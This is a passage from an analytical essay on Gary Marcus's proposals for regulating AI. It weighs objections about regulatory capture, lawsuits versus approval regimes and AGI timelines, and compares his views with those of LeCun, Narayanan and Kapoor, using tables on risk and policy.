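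The objection is fair when applied to the pause letter. Its signatories asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outsmart and replace us, and a colleague asked Marcus beforehand whether the letter would create "unjustified fears of imminent AGI." The pause also fit poorly with his argument about mediocre AI, because it would have delayed GPT-4's successors while leaving GPT-4 in use. The letter's other requests, such as audits and liability for harm, suited that argument better.

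The recall is more consistent with his views, and comparing a company's product to a car with bad brakes is still a serious criticism. His tone still varies a good deal. In the same month that newspapers reported his doubts about extinction, Marcus wrote in *Controlling AI* (2023) that if governments failed to stand up to big technology companies, "the fate of humanity may very well rest in the balance." He was more measured in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* (2025), where he advised readers of a book about AI and extinction neither to panic nor to dismiss it.

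### Whether approval protects the largest firms

A company with billions in revenue can afford a long safety review more easily than a startup can. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, described fears about AI as part of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy," according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Marcus also worried about regulatory capture in 2023, after Altman had endorsed his idea of an international agency, and he asked for independent scientists to help write the rules.

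By 2026 Marcus had put his name to a stronger version of the objection, in an article with Sonnenfeld and others. They reject mandatory approval of the most advanced models, in the form then under discussion, because only four or five firms could easily bear the cost. They add that most harm arises when someone uses a model, that people could switch to open models, and that no federal agency can do the testing. Yet they credit Marcus with proposing an FDA-like system in 2023, and he proposed one again seven months after the article appeared.

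These positions do not quite contradict each other. Marcus's 2023 plan applied to large-scale deployment and exempted small projects, whereas the plan the article rejects applied to the release of a model. The article also allows that someone might devise a better version. But two of its objections also apply to Marcus's plan. An agency would need expert staff, and people could still download an open model and run it themselves. International rules would help regulate companies that move abroad, but they would do much less to stop people from copying open models.

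The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that officials could use an approval system to punish companies they dislike, and would be more tempted to do so when the product can produce political speech. That danger exists without a law too. When the White House intervened over Mythos, it had no specific power to block a model and no published threshold for blocking one, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." A statute with clear criteria would give officials less discretion than that, though it would also make their power permanent.

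### Whether lawsuits are enough

At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley suggested simply letting people sue AI companies, since in his experience industries usually end up controlling their regulators. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that the law had gaps. For example, nobody was sure whether Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, also protected chatbots. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) recalls the exchange, argues for both liability and regulation, as in aviation, and says that Hawley now supports both.

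Another reason to want regulation as well as lawsuits is that a company may cause more damage than it can pay for. Hawley asked how IBM would like to face a $100 billion suit. But a company worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough. Lawsuits also work badly when the harm to each person is small, as with misinformation that slightly misleads millions of people.

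Marcus now concedes much of the objection for more ordinary harms. The first stage of the Fortune test would eliminate many bills, and its authors praise the attorneys general of Connecticut and Massachusetts for explaining how existing law already applies to AI. They are not entirely consistent about where existing law falls short. They write that state bills on automated hiring often duplicate civil rights law, but later list discriminatory hiring by AI among the harms that clearly need attention because existing law doesn't address them.

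### How much doubt should lower the urgency

Some critics think skepticism about AI makes people complacent, a charge covered in Mind Matters News' *Tech writer accuses AI skeptics of offering “phony comfort”*. Others could ask why Marcus wants regulation soon if he doubts that general AI is near. One reason is that most of the harms he describes are already happening. Whether the risks of AGI itself also call for early regulation depends on how long it takes to prepare.

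The table shows the chance that AGI arrives before good rules are ready, assuming the rules take five years to write and put into effect. It compares a doubter who puts the chance of AGI arriving at 3% a year with someone who puts it at 20%.

| Chance of AGI each year | Work on rules starts now | Work starts in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% |

Waiting adds 12 points to the doubter's risk and 22 to the other person's. In this example, doubt therefore roughly halves the added risk from delay but doesn't eliminate it. Five years may be optimistic, since the United States still has no agency of the kind Marcus requested in 2023.

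Early rules can also be bad. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and has already replaced its audit requirements with narrower ones on transparency. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. If general AI needs new methods more than scale, as Marcus argues, a small company might build it with far less computing power and escape such a law.

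He also argues that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves attention. In 2023 he imagined terrorists using language models to start a nuclear war or spread a pathogen. He had used 1% as a thought experiment, and said that the true chance was unknown but not zero. A rule is worth having if the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the rule's cost. For a loss of $10 trillion, cutting the chance from 1% to 0.9% would be worth $10 billion. This reasoning can justify a cheap precaution but not every precaution, and people know even less about how much a rule would help than about the chance of disaster. A rule that slowed AI down could also delay a useful drug.

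The Fortune article applies a stricter test, whether a harm is "demonstrable" and "measurable," and a catastrophe that has never happened is neither. But it treats threats to national security separately and supports testing whether advanced models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That is a more practical response to small risks than general precaution, because testers can check for a particular ability.

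### Skeptics who reach other conclusions

Yann LeCun shares Marcus's view that language models are not the way to AGI, but he has opposed regulating AI research and development. He thinks governments should regulate particular uses, and that large companies encourage fears of AI to shut out open models. In 2024 he compared urgent plans for controlling superhuman AI to demanding rules in 1925 for jets that could carry hundreds of passengers across oceans. The comparison is a good argument against rules for machines nobody knows how to build, but a weaker one against Marcus's other proposals, because in 1926 Congress introduced federal rules for pilots and the aircraft that already existed.

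The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend making society more resilient, for instance by strengthening defenses against cyberattacks. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few licensed developers because they think this would concentrate power and create new weak points. Like Marcus, they favor incident reporting and more transparency.

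Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Marcus mainly about how companies behave. They expect firms to adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, partly because safety rules already apply there. Marcus expects companies to release unreliable products quickly because other people bear much of the harm. Most American firms use AI only lightly, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but the incidents with agents support Marcus.

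People who disagree with Marcus about neural networks can still support his policy. Hinton, who dismissed hybrid systems, now also wants FDA-style approval for AI, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026). A person's opinion of deep learning is evidently a poor guide to the rules they want. Their trust in companies and government probably matters more.

### Which policies depend on the timeline

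| Policy | How its case depends on when AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| Liability, audits and disclosure of training data | Hardly at all, because they address existing products |
| Recalling faulty agents | Hardly at all, but it depends on what agents can do now |
| Testing for help with weapons and cyberattacks | Little, because these abilities can appear long before AGI |
| Approval before large-scale deployment | Somewhat, because the costs are easier to justify if much more powerful systems are coming soon |
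| An international agency | Somewhat, because it would take years to build |
| Pausing the training of more powerful models | Heavily, if the purpose is to prevent loss of control over AGI |
| Research on AI that can reason about human values | It may gain from a long timeline, which leaves time for results |

Marcus can therefore defend most of his list without changing his mind about AGI. The pause is the hardest item for him to defend, because he doesn't think training larger language models leads to AGI. He could still support a pause to give regulators time to deal with existing systems, but six months is very little time for that. The research funding suits his views best, since he told the Senate that AI able to reason about human values was "a long way away."
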